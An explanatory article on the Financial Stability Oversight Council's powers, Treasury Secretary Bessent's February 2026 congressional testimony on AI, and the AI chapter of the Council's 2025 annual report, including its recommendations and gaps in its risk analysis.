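# Scott Bessent's 2026 testimony to Congress on AI and financial stability

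## What the Financial Stability Oversight Council is and can do

On February 4, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent testified before the House Committee on Financial Services about the 2025 annual report of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). He testified about it in the Senate the next day. Bessent chairs the Council, a group of US financial regulators that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. Artificial intelligence is one of the report's four areas of focus, along with the market for US government debt, cyber risk and bank regulation.

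### Financial stability, systemic risk and AI

The Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the Council, does not define "financial stability", as Bessent points out in the letter that opens FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025). He writes that analysts have usually looked for weaknesses in firms or markets that could, in bad conditions, interrupt credit, payments and other critical services and so cause heavy losses in the wider system. The Federal Reserve's *Purpose and Framework* instead describes a stable system as one in which lenders and markets can give households and businesses the financing they need, in bad times as well as good.

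Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm or in one market will spread and damage the whole financial system. Suppose a software failure stops a large bank from sending payments for a day. Wages and suppliers' bills go unpaid, and other banks that were counting on that money to meet their own obligations run short of cash. Unsure how long the outage will last, they delay their own payments and stop making overnight loans. A securities dealer that has never used the faulty software now cannot renew the overnight loan it depends on, so it sells bonds in a hurry. The price of those bonds falls, and every other holder takes a loss. Each firm's response is prudent for that firm, but together these responses make the damage worse. *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reported that advanced AI models had heightened banks' fears of an outage that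 would keep them from sending money.

The later steps in that chain have a precedent in March 2020. Many companies borrow by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that often falls due in about 30 days, and sell new paper to pay off the old. That month, investors wanted cash, dealers grew less willing to buy the paper back, and demand for new paper fell sharply. The Federal Reserve, with the Treasury Secretary's approval, set up a special facility so that firms could keep refinancing their debts.

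Bessent wants to define financial stability more broadly. In the same letter, he argues that it also depends on long-term economic growth and on "economic security", roughly the country's capacity to produce what it needs and to obtain the resources it lacks. On that view, a regulation that holds back growth can itself be a risk to stability. A rule that slows a bank's adoption of AI may then count as such a risk, just as a failure of the technology would.

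The Council uses a broad definition of AI from federal law, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that people have set. This includes types of statistical tools that long predate chatbots. Generative AI, a newer kind, produces text, images, code or other content, and includes the large language models behind chatbots. An AI agent, also a newer kind, pursues a goal over several steps with some autonomy, adjusting to what it finds along the way. A bank employee might ask a generative model to summarize a loan application, then decide what to do next. An agent could fetch the application, compare it with other records and write to the customer for a missing document, so it may already have acted on a mistake before anyone checks its work.

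### Origin and membership

Congress created the Council in response to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, each federal regulator oversaw its own part of the financial system, and some observers, including regulators, blamed the gaps between those parts for the slow response to growing risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) also points to distress at Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and the insurer American International Group (AIG), which deepened the crisis. None of these firms was under the kind of federal supervision that banks faced. Some people proposed a new regulator for systemic risk, but Congress instead formed a committee of existing regulators.

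Section 112 of the Act, which appears in federal law as the U.S. Code's *Council authority*, gives the Council three purposes:

1. to identify risks to US financial stability that could arise from the distress, failure or ongoing activities of large, interconnected financial companies, or from outside the financial marketplace;
2. to promote market discipline, by ending any expectation among shareholders and creditors that the government will shield them from losses when such a company fails;
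3. to respond to emerging threats to the stability of the financial system.

Most AI developers are not financial companies, but the Council may study the risks they create because its mandate includes risks from outside the financial marketplace. That does not necessarily give it power over the developers themselves.

Section 111, *Financial Stability Oversight Council established* in the U.S. Code, gives the council ten voting members with one vote each. Four lead agencies that supervise banks and credit unions: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the National Credit Union Administration. Two lead the market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The other four are the Treasury Secretary, the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau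 and the Federal Housing Finance Agency, and an independent insurance expert appointed by the president. Five more members advise but don't vote: the directors of the Treasury offices for financial research and insurance, and one state official each for insurance, banking and securities.

One of FSOC's ten voting seats appears to be empty. The minutes of its September 10, 2025 meeting record thanks to the insurance member for his service (FSOC, 2025), and only nine members signed the annual report that December. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026) lists no insurance expert among those present.

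Section 111 makes the Treasury Secretary the Council's chairperson. The Congressional Research Service notes that the official proposal for such a council came from the Treasury. The Secretary calls the meetings, which must take place at least once a quarter, and in practice sets the agenda. Ordinary business is settled by a simple majority, but many of the more important decisions require the Secretary's own vote, which is effectively a veto. The Service observes that this arrangement could let a Secretary press an administration's policy on otherwise independent regulators, and that the Council's priorities change with its chair. Climate change went on and off the Council's list of priorities under the last three Secretaries. The prominence of AI on the current list is likewise partly due to Bessent, and a successor could reduce it.

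### Monitoring

The Council mostly monitors the financial system. It gathers information from its member agencies and, if it needs more, can direct the Office of Financial Research, one of the two Treasury offices with an advisory seat, to require reports from banks and other financial companies. Treasury staff present the results to members in a quarterly monitor. *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the monitor at the September 29, 2026 meeting covered markets, banks, households and technological innovation, and that the overall judgement was that the system remained resilient. The public learns little more than that, because the Council must keep the data it receives confidential and the chairperson can redact parts of the minutes.

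The Council is a small operation, with 36 full-time staff and a budget of $11 million in fiscal 2024. Its members approved $9.3 million for fiscal 2027. The member agencies have the expertise, the examiners, and nearly all the power to make and enforce rules.

### Recommendations

When the Council finds a problem that a member agency has the power to fix, it can recommend that the agency do so. If no agency has that power, the Council can recommend that Congress pass a new law. The force of a recommendation depends on how the Council makes it.

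The recommendations in the Council's annual report, including those on AI, are not binding. Section 112 requires the Council to make recommendations, but it does not require any agency, company or member of Congress to follow them or even reply. According to the Congressional Research Service, they usually advise agencies to monitor an issue or continue what they are already doing. The reports seldom contain requests to Congress, and Congress has not acted on those it has received, such as the call in several consecutive reports to reform the government-sponsored companies that finance mortgages. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges, however, that this regular coordination may prevent gaps and duplication.

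Section 120 of the Act gives the Council a more formal option. The Council first asks for public comment and then recommends new or stricter standards for a financial activity. According to the text on FindLaw, the responsible agency must impose those standards, or similar ones that the Council finds acceptable, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. The Council then reports the outcome to Congress. The Council has used this procedure once, in 2012, on money market funds, which take in investors' cash and lend it for short periods. The SEC's chair reportedly asked the Council to act because a majority of the SEC's commissioners would not vote for reform. The SEC later adopted new rules. This one case suggests that the procedure can move a reluctant agency, at least when the agency's head supports the change.

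In March 2026 the Council proposed guidance that would add an intermediate step. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2026), members could vote to notify an agency in writing of a potential risk and ask it to explain in writing, by a set date, what it proposes to do. The guidance was still not final in July.

### Designation

The Council's strongest power is to designate a nonbank financial company, such as an insurer or a large lender without a bank charter, for supervision by the Federal Reserve under section 113. The members must weigh eleven factors, including the company's debt, its reliance on short-term funding and its ties to other large firms, and find that its distress, or the nature and scale of its activities, could threaten US financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree. With nine members in office, that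 means six votes. The Federal Reserve then writes the standards the company must meet.

The Council has designated four companies, none of which is still designated: AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013, and MetLife in 2014. MetLife sued, and a federal court threw out its designation in 2016. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), for the meeting of December 11, summarize the judge's reasons. The judge found that the Council had not assessed how likely MetLife was to get into distress, had not adequately traced and measured how that distress would harm the system, and had ignored what designation would cost the company. The Council itself released the other three between 2016 and 2018. GE Capital had by then sold $272 billion of assets and cut its short-term funding by 86 percent, which is roughly what designation should encourage, but Prudential had grown.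 The Federal Reserve never completed the special standards for designated companies, so none of the four ever had to meet them.

The Oversight Council has not used the power since then. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight (CIGFO), made up of the member agencies' inspectors general, reported in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. The Oversight Council said no company was under consideration. The draft guidance of March 2026, which the members approved unanimously according to the U.S. Treasury, would make the Oversight Council less likely to use the power again. Under the draft, it would first address risky activities across the system and turn to single companies only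 if that failed. It would also have to conduct a cost-benefit analysis, and "threat to the financial stability of the United States" would mean a threat of severe damage to the broader economy, a higher bar than the 2023 guidance set.

The Council would struggle to use section 113 on the AI industry, even if it wanted to. The section covers nonbank financial companies, which, according to CIGFO's summary of the law, are those "primarily engaged in financial activities". A developer that sells models to banks, or a cloud company that runs them, does not seem to qualify, however many banks depend on it. The Council can also designate payment and settlement systems. Eight have held that status since 2012, including the Clearing House Payments Company, which runs a large interbank payment network. Their regulators can demand stronger risk management, which would be relevant to an outage like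 the one described earlier, whatever its cause.

### The annual report and the testimony

Section 112(a)(2)(N) requires the Council to report to Congress and testify every year. The report must cover the Council's activities, important market and regulatory developments, emerging threats to stability and any designations, and recommend ways to make markets sounder and more competitive. After the report goes to Congress, Section 112(c) requires the chairperson to appear before the House Financial Services Committee and the Senate Banking Committee to discuss the Council's plans and answer questions. Majority staff of the House Committee on Financial Services (2026), in *February 4, 2026, Full Committee Hearing*, cited that provision as the basis for Bessent's appearance.

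The report and the hearing require the chairperson to account for the Council's work in public, though in some years Congress held no hearing. Congress has few other regular ways to oversee the Council. The Council is funded by a charge on bank holding companies with more than $250 billion in assets, so lawmakers do not vote on its budget each year as they do for most of the Treasury, and it can meet in private.

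With each report, the law also requires each of the other voting members to sign a statement to Congress, either affirming that public bodies and private firms are already doing all they reasonably can to keep the financial system stable or describing what more those bodies and firms should do. In December 2025 all nine signatories chose the second option and jointly called on agencies to address the report's recommendations in full. Section 112 sets no penalty for agencies that do not.

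## What Bessent told the House and the Senate in February 2026

AI took up a small part of Bessent's two days of testimony to Congress. He supported its use in finance and said that hostile states and criminals could use it against the financial system. He announced no new rules for AI.

### The written statement

Bessent's written statements to the House committee (*Statement from Secretary of the Treasury Scott Bessent*) and the Senate committee (*Statement of Secretary Scott K. H. Bessent*, 2026) differ only in the greeting. Each is about 730 words long, and more than half of it is about bank regulation and economic growth.

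He mainly criticized "regulation by reflex", by which he meant that regulators react to crises instead of preventing them. He compared them to a hazmat team cleaning up a spill. He wrote that bank regulators under President Biden worried about climate and reputation, which have "no clear nexus to safety and soundness", and that questions of management and governance distracted examiners from the real dangers. He presented the three large bank failures of 2023 as the predictable result. He offered no evidence for that link, and American Banker, in *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent House testimony*, noted that many Republicans in Congress had made the same argument at the time.

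Bessent then repeated the argument from his letter in the annual report that regulation can threaten stability by holding back growth. Growth, he wrote, strengthens the finances of households, businesses and banks, so they default less often, and economic security leaves the country less exposed to shocks from abroad. He warned agencies against trying to remove all risk, which would bring "the stability of the graveyard". This reasoning works better for growth that comes from rising incomes than for growth that depends on heavy borrowing, because the debts cause defaults when the boom ends. Democrats on both committees worried that investment in AI carried this risk.

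Bessent also said the Council should look for weaknesses that could lead to a systemic crisis and encourage private firms to reduce them before it recommends more regulation. He said it should also support efforts to cut existing rules that hold back lending, investment and innovation. He did not apply this approach to AI specifically, but his statement does not exempt AI from it.

Bessent's testimony then covers four policy areas in a short paragraph each. On the market for government debt, he named two working groups. On cyber risk, he listed information sharing, joint monitoring and exercises, and stressed that regulated firms need to manage the risks of using third-party providers. On bank regulation, he asked for attention to material risks and for lighter burdens, especially on community banks.

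Bessent wrote two sentences on AI, totaling 36 words. He said the Council "is prioritizing the responsible use of artificial intelligence to strengthen financial stability" and is working with public and private partners, including foreign ones, to make the system more resilient "while closely monitoring emerging risks". He presented AI mainly as a way to strengthen the financial system and secondarily as a possible source of trouble. He did not define "responsible" or name any particular risk, and his paragraph on cyber risk does not mention AI.

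### AI in the House hearing

The House hearing lasted about three hours and twenty minutes. Six members raised AI with Bessent, according to the automatic captions to C-SPAN's *The Hearing Room Treasury Secy. Bessent Testifies on U.S. Economy* (2026). The captions have errors and gaps, but the AI exchanges are clear enough to follow.

Chairman French Hill, an Arkansas Republican, asked the broadest question. He said AI could improve customer service, fight fraud and help banks and brokers comply with the rules, and asked for Bessent's philosophy of overseeing it. Bessent divided his answer into service and security. On service, he hoped the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, could use AI to cut customers' waiting times. On security, he spoke of "alerting everyone to the risk of what is going on". He called AI "a transformative change" and offered to work with Congress so that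 the technology "does not move too far ahead of the legislation". He said little about his philosophy of oversight. His only example came from a tax agency, and he did not say how a supervisor should examine a bank's AI.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said he expected AI to "revolutionize financial services". He pointed out that the Council's report also mentions vendor concentration as a challenge, and asked how the Council could allow adoption while encouraging competition. Bessent replied that in quick technology cycles "the technology gets ahead of the regulation", so government and industry should work together to keep the two in step. He added that AI gives more tools to both state and independent attackers, but he did not address vendor concentration.

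Gottheimer then asked what the Treasury was doing about security. Bessent described regular tabletop exercises, in which officials and private firms talk through their response to an imagined attack. He recalled that someone had hacked the Treasury itself before he arrived. The Treasury attributed the hack to a state actor.

FedScoop's *Treasury pushing for ‘robust’ use of AI in banking* (2026) connects that exchange with one on cyber defense between Bessent and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. Garbarino asked how the administration was strengthening cybersecurity at the financial regulators after breaches at two of them the year before. Bessent said the Treasury constantly assessed new threats and had recently brought a group of firms together for a large conference on best practices. Neither man mentions AI in C-SPAN's captions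 of this exchange, so it is weak evidence of any policy on AI, though it is good evidence that Bessent prefers to defend the system by bringing firms together voluntarily.

Mike Lawler, another New York Republican, asked about fraud. Bessent called AI "a blessing and a curse". He thought that with proper management and help from private firms, it could reduce the number of Americans who fall for scams, but that it would also let criminals "pull off bigger scams". Lawler then said that a small number of cloud and AI companies increasingly controlled the infrastructure that financial firms use, and asked how the Council was assessing what an outage or cyber incident at one of them would do to financial stability. Lawler's time had run out, so Hill told Bessent to answer in writing.

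Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed Bessent on explainability, meaning whether anyone can say why an AI system reached a decision. A bank that relies on such a system to refuse a loan may be unable to give the applicant a reason. Lynch said the Council's 2024 report had treated this as a potential risk to financial stability, along with bias in credit decisions, whereas the 2025 report concentrated on removing regulatory impediments. Bessent answered that the Council was charged with financial stability and wanted to use AI to make the system more resilient. He granted that explainability "could be a concern", but said the Council did not regard it as a priority for financial stability.

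He made the same distinction when Nikema Williams, a Georgia Democrat, asked about discrimination against Black small-business owners. He said it was a concern to him, but not a financial stability concern. Williams also asked what regulators should do if AI made discrimination in lending worse. Her time ran out too, so that question also went to Bessent in writing, with a deadline of March 11.

The Council can reasonably distinguish harm to individuals from harm to the financial system, since an unfair refusal can wreck a family's plans without weakening any bank. But a lack of explainability can cause both kinds of harm. A bank that cannot see why its model approves loans may not notice when the model starts to approve bad ones, and if many banks use similar models, their losses could come at the same time. Lynch talked about applicants who never learn why a bank turned them down, which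 made it easier for Bessent to treat the whole matter as consumer protection.

In his opening statement, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, raised concerns about the "AI circular investment bubble", referring to deals in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. House Democrats had written to Bessent about it in November 2025, and Foster called the reply "insufficient, dismissive and dangerous to our economy". When Foster later asked how many people were working on the problem, Bessent said the work involved all the agencies. "I could say 2000, but that wouldn't be correct," he added, because some people might spend only an hour a day on it. Bessent promised to send a reply, and Foster asked for more detail than in the first one.

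### Senator Rounds and "gradual" adoption

At the Senate hearing, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican and co-chair of the Senate AI Caucus, asked Bessent about the biggest impediments to banks "adopting AI responsibly", especially in compliance, fraud detection and risk management. According to FedScoop, Bessent said there was still "a great amount of learning to do". He said the agencies had so far worked with private firms "to implement in a gradual way", with "robust usage of AI" as the intended result. He called AI "a great tool" but added that it "can be a risk through state and non-state actors".

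When Rounds asked about impediments, the only one Bessent gave was a lack of knowledge. He did not name any rule that stands in a bank's way, although the Council's own report calls on agencies to look for regulatory impediments. He described only the risk that state and non-state actors, meaning governments, criminal groups and others, might use AI to attack banks. A bank can also lose money without being attacked, because its own model misjudges borrowers or a vendor's service fails.

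Rounds, who has introduced a bill to create AI testing labs at the financial agencies, then asked whether a "time-limited AI sandbox" would help. A sandbox lets a firm test an AI product for a limited period, under relaxed or adapted rules, while a regulator watches. In his reply, Bessent encouraged the idea but did not endorse the bill. He called the sandbox a "very interesting option", said "we are considering that moving forward" and offered to work with the senator's staff.

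Bessent used the word "gradual" without giving dates or saying which banks or which uses of AI should come first. An examiner therefore could not use his answer to tell a bank that it was moving too fast.

The word could instead imply that banks would use AI more widely only after meeting some standard. His comment about learning suggests this reading, but he did not say what banks and regulators still had to learn or who would decide that they had learned enough. A sandbox could set such a standard if a product had to perform well in it before wider release, but Bessent was only considering a sandbox.

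His House remarks about keeping regulation in step with technology come closer to setting a condition, but they could mean either that banks should wait for the rules or that the rules should catch up with the banks. The second reading fits his written statement better, since he wanted the Council to encourage private firms to deal with risks before it recommended more regulation.

Bessent used "gradual" to describe how he thought the agencies had worked so far, so the word doesn't commit the government to any pace or condition. He could not have set a binding timetable through the Council anyway, because the power to make rules for banks belongs to its member agencies.

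### Press accounts and the record

FedScoop reported in its headline that the Treasury is "pushing for" robust use of AI. That is a fair summary of Bessent's answer as a whole, but his wording was slightly ambiguous. He said "we are pushing very hard" just after mentioning hostile actors and a public-private partnership, so he may have meant a push for adoption, for better defenses or for both.

Two articles by the Indian news agency IANS are less reliable. *AI emerges as new risk for US financial system*, about the Senate hearing, calls AI "a priority risk" and reports that Bessent told Congress regulators are "stepping up oversight" of it. But in the remarks it quotes, the Council is prioritizing the "responsible use" of AI and monitoring "emerging risk", the same language as in the written statement. Bessent treated AI as a priority and said that it carries risks, but calling it a priority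 risk reverses his emphasis, and none of his quoted remarks promises stricter oversight.

The other article, IANS's *AI emerges as new financial stability test for US*, covers the House hearing. It contains the most striking warning attributed to Bessent in any of these accounts, that "poorly understood or unchecked use could worsen shocks" in times of stress. IANS does not put the warning in quotation marks. The warning is not in the written statement or C-SPAN's captions, and FedScoop does not report it.

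IANS also credits Bessent with a warning that heavy reliance on a few AI vendors could amplify the damage from cyberattacks or technical failures. In the captions, Gottheimer and Lawler bring up vendor concentration, but Bessent does not discuss it with either of them. The article's next quotation, about nation-state actors and criminal groups, comes from the cyber risk paragraph of his written statement. The reporter may have taken both warnings from the Council's report and attributed them to its chairman. The captions have gaps, so Bessent may have said something similar aloud, but on present evidence neither warning should count as his testimony. The article does quote him accurately on explainability.

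### The rest of the hearings

Coverage of the hearings for the financial industry included little about AI. American Banker published twelve live posts on the House hearing, none of them about AI. The CRE Finance Council (CREFC), a trade group for commercial real estate lenders, did not mention AI in its summary of both days, *Treasury Secretary Bessent Testifies at FSOC Oversight Hearings* (2026).

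Tariffs and inflation caused some of the sharpest quarrels in the House. Maxine Waters of California, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Bessent whether he had once told investors in writing that "tariffs are inflationary". He said no. As they argued, he kept talking over her, and she asked Hill, "Can you shut him up?" Bessent answered, "Can you maintain some level of dignity," according to ABC News' *'Can you shut him up?'* (2026). Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, later produced a letter from January 2024 that contained the words about tariffs. Bessent replied that he wanted to correct the mistake if he had made one, and that he had also been mistaken about tariffs.

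The loudest exchange concerned World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency firm. The Abu Dhabi royal family had bought roughly 49 percent of the firm the year before, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Bessent testifies on U.S. financial stability in House hearing* (2026). Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, wanted Bessent to commit to pausing any bank charter connected to the firm until Congress had seen a review of its conflicts of interest. Bessent pointed out that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which handles charters, is independent. Newsday (2026) reported that Meeks shouted at him to stop "being a flunky".

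The Senate hearing was calmer, but it too was mostly about subjects other than AI. Senators asked about a crypto markets bill and its effect on bank deposits, and about delayed federal money for community lenders, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bessent fields lawmaker questions on crypto and deposits, CDFI Fund* (2026). Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Bessent to promise that the Justice Department would not sue or investigate Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, if Warsh did not cut interest rates as the president wished. Bessent replied, "That is up to the President," according to the transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *At Hearing, Bessent Admits to Warren That It's "Up to President Trump"* (2026).

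Democrats in both chambers also attacked the deregulation at the center of Bessent's statement. Waters told the House committee that the country had "seen this movie before" and that deregulation had led directly to the 2008 crisis. She accused the administration of shutting down the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and dropping cases against firms that had admitted to fraud.

Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, said that community banks had capital worth about 10.1 percent of their assets, against 5.8 percent at the largest banks, whose failure would do far more damage. Capital absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. She added that a recent rule change would cut the capital of the largest banks' subsidiaries by $219 billion. Bessent answered that the largest banks' assets could be more liquid, meaning easier to sell quickly. He also said that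 much of the excess capital had gone into US government debt, which helped keep interest rates low for people who wanted a mortgage or a business loan. These are reasons to require less capital, but they don't establish how much less would be safe.

In the Senate, Warren argued that weaker safeguards could invite another crisis and said that private credit, loans made by investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets, "looks like a ticking time bomb". IANS's *Fiery Senate clash on US economy, banks* contrasts this with Bessent's line that agencies should not try to create a "zero-risk financial system", but that line comes from his written statement and was not an answer to her point about private credit. He had addressed deregulation more directly in the House, where he told Roger Williams, a Texas Republican, that he wanted a safe, sound and smart system and "not deregulation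 at any cost". He usually cited small banks as his example. He said about half of them had disappeared in 15 years, and he blamed rules that treated a bank with $200 million in assets like Bank of America.

Neither Waters nor Warren seems to have made AI a main theme. Waters does not mention it in C-SPAN's captions. IANS reports Warren's warning that financial innovation without safeguards could amplify shocks, but does not quote her on AI. She had been much more specific in an earlier letter to Bessent, in which she and three other Democratic senators wrote that AI companies unable to service their debts could set off "a broader financial crisis". FindKnowDo's *Senate Democrats Demand Investigation into AI Debt Risks* summarizes the letter. The senators wanted the Council to compel data from lenders outside the banking system, and they asked Bessent to confirm a formal investigation by February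 13, eight days after he testified.

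## The AI chapter of the Council's 2025 report

The two sentences on AI in Bessent's written statement summarize a chapter of about three pages in the annual report. That chapter, Section 3.4, "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Promote Financial Stability", is mostly about what AI could do for banks, insurers and regulators, with one paragraph on the risks.

### Areas of focus and workstreams

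AI appears on two partly overlapping lists in the report, each with four items. The first list contains the areas of focus, which Bessent presented to Congress and on which FSOC makes recommendations. The second contains the workstreams, which he announces in his opening letter. These are groups of agency staff who are to carry out the Council's priorities in 2026.

| Area of focus | Corresponding workstream |
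|---|---|
| Market for US government debt | Market resilience (also short-term funding, shares and credit) |
| Cyber risk | Crisis preparedness (also quantum computing and geopolitical risk) |
| Bank regulation | None |
| AI | AI |
| None | Household resilience |

The household group will look for early signs of stress in families' borrowing and access to credit. Bank regulation has no workstream of its own, perhaps because the banking agencies were already rewriting their rules.

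### Definition and investment

FSOC uses the broad definition of AI in federal law that President Trump's Executive Order 14179 adopted in January 2025. The definition covers both an older filter for suspicious payments and an agent that places trades on its own. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the other, and the chapter's figures cover several kinds of AI.

The chapter then gives a short history of AI, from deep learning, which finds patterns in large data sets, to the agents of "the last year". As evidence that markets expect AI to become the dominant new technology, FSOC reports that global corporate investment in AI reached $252 billion in 2024. It cites Stanford University's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* and a United Nations report on technology.

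The figure shows that companies around the world were investing heavily in AI. It covers the whole economy, so it does not show how much banks spent, and it does not measure returns. Its implications for financial stability are ambiguous, because more investment could bring more growth but also means larger losses if the expected revenue does not come. The chapter uses the figure only as a sign of confidence.

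### Productivity

FSOC's case for AI as a source of stability starts with productivity, which it calls the foundation of economic growth. It reports estimates that generative AI makes individual workers 12 to 56 percent more productive, and says the quality of work may rise by 40 percent. The endnote cites a 2025 OECD paper and *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and eight colleagues, published by Harvard Business School.

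Figures like these can show that people did particular tasks faster or better with AI, but they don't measure gains for a whole job or a whole bank. If an analyst spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing summaries and AI makes her 56 percent more productive at it, the summaries take about six and a half hours, which frees roughly 9 percent of her week. The range is also too wide to describe a single effect, so a bank would need to know which tasks fall near the low end and which near the high end. Current gains could well be larger, though, because an experiment from 2023 tested models far weaker than today's.

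None of this directly concerns financial stability. A bank that processes loan applications faster will probably earn more, but it is safer only if its decisions are at least as good as before. The benefits may also come slowly. FSOC cites a Goldman Sachs finding that chief executives expect significant effects in three to ten years, whereas investors and lenders are putting up the money now.

### Lending, trading, insurance and compliance

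FSOC hopes that AI will help lenders use "alternative data", such as the record of money flowing through an account, to assess people with little or no credit history. Someone who has never borrowed but has paid the rent on time for ten years might then get a loan. The endnote cites a joint statement by five regulators from December 2019, well before the current generative models. Much of the benefit probably comes from the data, and a lender could get some of that benefit with an ordinary statistical model. This wider lending helps stability only if the model still ranks borrowers correctly in a recession, and a lender cannot be sure that it will before a recession happens.

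The uses the chapter lists for asset managers are tailored advice, analysis of market sentiment, tests of investment strategies under hypothetical conditions, and automated order placement. Insurers use AI to model catastrophes, match prices more closely to risks and process claims. Many kinds of firms use it to manage capital and liquidity, strengthen their cyber defenses and detect fraud. The link to stability is clearest for liquidity, because a bank that foresees a cash shortage a day earlier can borrow before the need is urgent. But FSOC offers no evidence on how often AI gives such warnings, and most of the chapter's sentences about benefits contain "can", "may" or "potential".

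In this part of the chapter, FSOC discusses use cases for AI, but the sources for its list also cover other topics. One of them, a 2025 report on AI by the international body of securities regulators, is subtitled *Use Cases, Risks, and Challenges*.

### Community banks

FSOC is more cautious about small banks. It believes they could use AI to serve their local customers better, but notes that they often lack the money, data and specialists to build their own tools. They can buy tools from financial technology companies or partner with them, but then they depend on systems they don't fully control.

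U.S. Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* records that firms and others who answered an earlier request for information had already raised both the shortage of resources and the dependence on outside providers. This dependence matters to the whole financial system when many small banks buy from the same vendor, because they could all make the same mistake at once, even though each is too small to threaten the system alone.

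FSOC does not take that last step. Gottheimer told Bessent in the House that the report mentions vendor concentration. The closest passage in the AI chapter is this paragraph, which discusses dependence but not how many banks share a provider. The report's summary of the cyber chapter comes closer, referring to the "limited substitutability" of some outside services.

### Regulators' own use of AI

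The chapter also describes how regulators can use AI to check whether firms' filings comply with the rules, watch trading and oversee payment systems. One unnamed FSOC member agency used machine learning to find likely errors in filings, with fewer false alarms and much less manual review. Foreign regulators use generative AI for more ambitious work, including stress tests and simulations of bank failures. Staff can also use it to draft summaries, emails and code.

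FSOC adds that some agencies use AI to identify financial crises and develop early warning systems, citing two journal articles about methods in an endnote. Such articles can show that a method is promising, but they are poor evidence that a regulator would act on its warnings.

FSOC writes that another member agency used AI to improve its fraud detection, "resulting in prevention and recovery of over $4 billion in improper payments". The endnote cites a Treasury press release from October 2024, so the agency is Bessent's own department, and the result dates from the last full fiscal year before he arrived. The release's title credits "Enhanced Fraud Detection Processes, Including Machine Learning AI", so AI was one of several methods, and the title doesn't give its share of the $4 billion.

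The total also combines money officials recovered, which they can count, with an estimate of how much more would have been lost without prevention. Even if AI deserved credit for all of it, the case would show only that a government department can use AI to protect its own payments. FSOC places the case in a paragraph on supervision, but it is not evidence that AI helps examiners find weak banks.

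### The paragraph on risks

A two-sentence paragraph on risks, roughly 100 words long, follows the discussion of benefits. FSOC first calls for monitoring so that member agencies understand, and financial firms manage, "misuse by malicious actors, as well as national security, cyber, or other unanticipated risks". It then asks firms to keep monitoring their exposure to AI companies, whose valuations are based on expectations of strong future earnings, and Council members to keep monitoring AI's effects on financial firms, jobs, households and the wider economy.

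The point about valuations is the most specific, because a bank would at least know where to look. The rest are broad categories, with no explanation of how any of them would cause a loss or spread from one firm to another.

A fuller account was at hand. The Financial Stability Board's *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the work of an international body that the G20 countries created after the 2008 crisis. It identifies four weaknesses that AI could make worse:

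1. dependence on outside providers, especially when there are only a few of them;
2. market correlations, which arise when many firms rely on similar models and so buy or sell together;
3. cyber risk;
4. model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used, along with poor data and governance.

FSOC's chapter mentions cyber risk and touches on outside providers in its remarks about small banks, but it omits market correlations and model risk. It cites the international report in an endnote, but only to support what it says about regulators' own use of AI.

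The European Systemic Risk Board's *AI and systemic risk* (2025), published in the same month, covers the subject at greater length. It runs to nearly 50 pages before its references, with separate parts on how AI might create systemic risk and on what regulators and supervisors could do about it. A chapter in a general report will be shorter than a study of one subject, but the Council's chapter still gives three paragraphs to the administration's efforts to speed up the use of AI.

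The Council's staff were considering more risks than the chapter lists. At the December 11 meeting where the members approved the report, Christina Skinner, the Treasury official who runs the Council's work, described what the AI group would examine. According to FSOC's minutes, she mentioned market integrity, possible mismatches between investment in AI and its adoption, and dependencies in credit, energy and supply chains. A mismatch would mean that companies had built more than their customers wanted to use, which is close to the House and Senate Democrats' worry about an AI bubble.

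The single word "cyber" soon looked inadequate. By the end of August 2026, Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board, was calling the cyber risk from the most advanced AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

### The four recommendations

The chapter ends with four recommendations. In the first, FSOC recommends that member agencies use its new AI working group to look for ways in which AI could make the financial system more resilient, and to monitor the risks. The group is also to find good uses of AI for the agencies themselves, and to give officials and companies a place to discuss regulations that impede "responsible adoption". In the other three, FSOC supports work that was already going on:

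- the agencies' efforts to encourage responsible use of AI by the firms they regulate;
- cooperation between the Treasury, a committee of financial regulators and its counterpart in the industry;
- discussions with foreign authorities.

These recommendations are modest, even for a nonbinding report. An agency could satisfy the first by sending someone to meetings. FSOC does not ask banks to test their models in any particular way or ask examiners to look at anything new. In the cyber chapter, by contrast, FSOC asks Congress to pass a law giving the housing finance regulator adequate powers to deal with risks from outside providers.

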